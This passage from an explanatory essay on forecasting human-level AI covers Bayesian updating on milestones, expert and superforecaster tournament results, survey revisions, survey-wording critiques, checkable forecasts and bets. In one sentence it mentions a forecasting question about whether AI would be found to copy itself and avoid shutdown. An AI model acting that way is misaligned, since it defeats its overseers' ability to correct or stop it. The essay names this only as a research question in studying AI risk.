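If AI reaches the milestone, the new confidence in each view is its share of that total, by Bayes' rule. The slow view contributed 0.035, so confidence in it falls from 70% to 0.035 ÷ 0.185, or about 19%. If the three years pass without the milestone, confidence in the slow view rises only to about 82%, because that outcome was quite likely on the fast view too. If both views had put the chance at 50%, the forecaster's confidence in the slow view would have stayed at 70%, however impressive the milestone.

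Reaching the milestone changes the forecast for human-level AI only if the two views also disagree about when it will arrive. If the chance of arrival by 2040 is 10% on the slow view and 80% on the fast one, reaching the milestone raises the forecaster's overall estimate from 31% to 67%.

But a third view could be that AI advances quickly for some years and then stalls, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If the forecaster had split the 30% equally between the fast view and this one, reaching the milestone would raise the overall chance from 20.5% to only about 38%. The milestone is equally likely on both views, so reaching it isn't evidence for one over the other. A sceptic can therefore accept every recent benchmark result and still consistently expect human-level AI late in the century, but needs a reason to expect the stall.

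Reaching a second milestone with the same odds would cut confidence in the slow view to about 2% if the two milestones were independent. The second would add much less evidence if a single new model reached both.

The 2022 tournament provides real numbers for a rough calculation. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should afterwards have trusted the experts' view about 79%. The groups also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and gave 9% and 1%. Weighting those answers by the new trust moves the combined chance from 5% to about 7%. The Olympiad result strongly favours one group, but that group didn't expect AGI by 2030 either. (This keeps each group's 2030 forecast fixed, though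 both groups would probably revise theirs after such a surprise.)

### Accuracy and views of long-run risk

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

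So we can't use this record to decide whose view of long-run risk to trust. It is much weaker evidence still about when human-level AI will arrive, because many of the settled questions weren't about AI, and a low estimate of risk doesn't imply a late date.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Yet both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for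 the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views. The follow-up therefore asked participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

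The report illustrates a fairly informative question with a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. If an event with a 20% chance happened, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4%, and if it didn't, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. These figures imply that the event is about 3.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. In the invented example above, the milestone was ten times as likely on one view as on the other, and even that ratio would raise this sceptic's estimate to only about 9%.

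Participants thought progress in many AI capabilities would be weak evidence about catastrophic risk. It should be more informative about dates, since date forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI gains abilities.

### What revisions show

Forecasters also revise their dates before anyone can check them. These revisions are weaker evidence than an accuracy score, because two forecasters can move toward each other and both be wrong. The AI Impacts surveys provide the longest record of revisions. In the table below, the first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last comes from Portfolio.

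| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(The AI Impacts write-up of the 2022 survey gives 37 years, so some sources say 2059.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. But across 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, forecasts moved only one year earlier on average. If respondents had based their distant dates on nearer ones, we would expect these shifts to be closer in size. The median date implied by the fraction-covered method also moved earlier, from 2056 in the 2016 answers to 2042, or 19 years away, in the 2023 answers.

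Each round surveyed mostly different people, so some of the movement could come from who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by contacting the 2016 respondents again in 2019 and matching the answers of 49 people. This group, the only one asked twice, had moved its date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The surveys turned sharply toward earlier dates three years after this follow-up.

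A steady drift in a forecast can reveal a bias, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise a probability should raise it today. In the invented example, confidence in the slow view has an 18.5% chance of falling to 19% and an 81.5% chance of rising to 82%. Apart from rounding, the weighted average of these two outcomes is the original 70%. Someone whose probability of AI by 2040 rises year after year has probably been leaving out something predictable, such as continued improvement in algorithms.

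This rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median stays the same number of years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without human-level AI. The passing of time could therefore explain about three of the 14 years by which the 49 respondents moved, but it can't explain a move toward earlier dates.

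The survey record is still too short to prove a bias. It contains three revisions of the HLMI date, and if each were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, all three would move it in the same direction a quarter of the time. The first revision moved it by only one year, and over that same period the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

The size of a revision can also be evidence of bias. Cotra's 2020 model gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by what later became the median date. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 50%, the event should happen half the time. Someone who starts at 10% should therefore reach 50% at most one time in five, since otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. So an unbiased forecaster should make a revision this large only rarely. Many forecasters making it at once is only slightly stronger evidence of bias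 than one doing so, because they were all reacting to the same few AI models.

According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for weak and strong versions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five. Individual forecasters have been less consistent. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029, and in November Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, expected it in 2027. The definitions differ a little, but he clearly changed direction. Unbiased forecasters sometimes do that, as do people who overreact to each new result.

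### The expert panel's question

Revised forecasts are useful only if readers know what they mean. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from the same month, objected to the survey question that produced those figures.

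Experts had to choose among three scenarios. In the slowest, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The post argued that such a high minimum might push answers toward fast progress. One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents chose the "best matching" scenario, so the slowest one also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slowest scenario. Measuring how much the wording affected the answers would require a second version of the question with a lower minimum.

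The other objection was right. The panel's members had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was, and the institute had reported the average prediction as a probability.

An expert's probability for a scenario can differ a lot from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 23%, but the most likely share is 3%. She could reasonably give either as her forecast of the panel's choices, though her probability is 30%. By December 2025 the institute had reworded its result so that the 23% describes panel members' expected choices.

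### Making a distant forecast checkable

A long-run forecast can be tested early if the forecaster chooses a measure in advance, gives probabilities for its values at dates before the forecast's end, and names a judge. The forecaster should also state the conditions under which the forecast applies and a result that would change their mind.

Bostrom is the named judge of the tournament's 2030 question. Naming a judge avoids arguments about who decides, but the answer depends on one man's idea of AGI and his willingness to give a verdict. A panel would depend less on any one person, though its members may disagree even about what AI can do today.

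Forecasters need to define a forecast's conditions as carefully as its yardstick. Lifland and colleagues reasonably assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but to make the forecast checkable, they would need to specify how long a pause must last to count as one. Hanson's 2012 estimate of at least a century applied "at current rates". If progress speeds up, he can say that the condition failed, so no result could contradict the estimate. A condition should concern something other than what is being forecast, such as a war or a ban. Forecasts can also influence what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that the chip industry planned around Moore's law, which helped make it come true.

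They suggest that people should change their minds if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Even this test needs a definition, because the length of project AI can manage depends so much on how easy the work is to check.

The table restates Hanson's estimate in this form, using a program he admired in 2012 that described short videos. The 8% is real, but the human score, the probability and the other terms are invented.

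| Part of the forecast | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Yardstick | Share of sentences about a fixed set of unseen clips that describe a salient event: 8% in 2012 |
| Human level | 80%, scored by people describing the same clips |
| Interim value | 12% in 2022, with a 5% chance of 19% or more |
| Judge | Paid raters who don't know whether a person or a program wrote each sentence |
| Condition | No war or ban that halts AI research for more than a year |
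| Result that would change the forecaster's mind | 19% or more in 2022 |

If programs would have scored zero in 1992, they covered a tenth of the distance to human level in twenty years, which is the upper end of Hanson's range. At constant speed, they gain 0.4 percentage points a year. If the speed doubles every decade, the score reaches about 19% in 2022 and 40% in 2032. A score of at least 19% in 2022 has roughly a 50% chance if progress is accelerating and a 5% chance if it is constant, the same probabilities as in the Bayes example. After seeing such a score, a forecaster who had been 70% confident of constant speed would have become only 19% confident, after ten years instead of a century.

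Nobody ran this test, and one narrow task can't represent a whole field. The measure also can't represent the lower end of Hanson's range, because people would have to score 160% for 8% to be a twentieth of the distance. A fair test would need several tasks, and people who disagreed about the pace of progress would need to have chosen them in 2012.

### Betting on the date

People who bet publicly have to settle the terms, and they lose money if their confidence was misplaced. Hanson's even-odds bet with Joshua Fox on brain emulation and his later bet with Matthew Barnett are both public, so others can hold him to them.

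These bets are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, though, because they are about which kind comes first. Either side could win in 2035 or in 2135. Accepting even odds also shows only that each person thought their own side was at least 50% likely to win, so their actual estimate could have been 51% or 95%.

Long bets also tie up money. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in thirty years, and both sides give up that growth if they set aside a fixed stake. Hanson and Fox avoided this by staking stock-market funds. Staking funds doesn't help someone who expects advanced AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, because winning would then be worth almost nothing to them. Such a person should refuse even a bet they are likely to win, unless the other side pays in advance and is repaid with interest if advanced AI doesn't arrive.

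Bets on interim values avoid most of these problems. In the video example, a believer in constant speed could stake $400 against $100 that the 2022 score would stay below 19%. That person would expect to gain $75, and a believer in acceleration who took the other side would expect to gain $150, so both should accept. Supporters of the fast and stalling views couldn't make such a bet on the early milestone, because they agree on its probability. They would have to bet on the first year in which only one side expects a stall.
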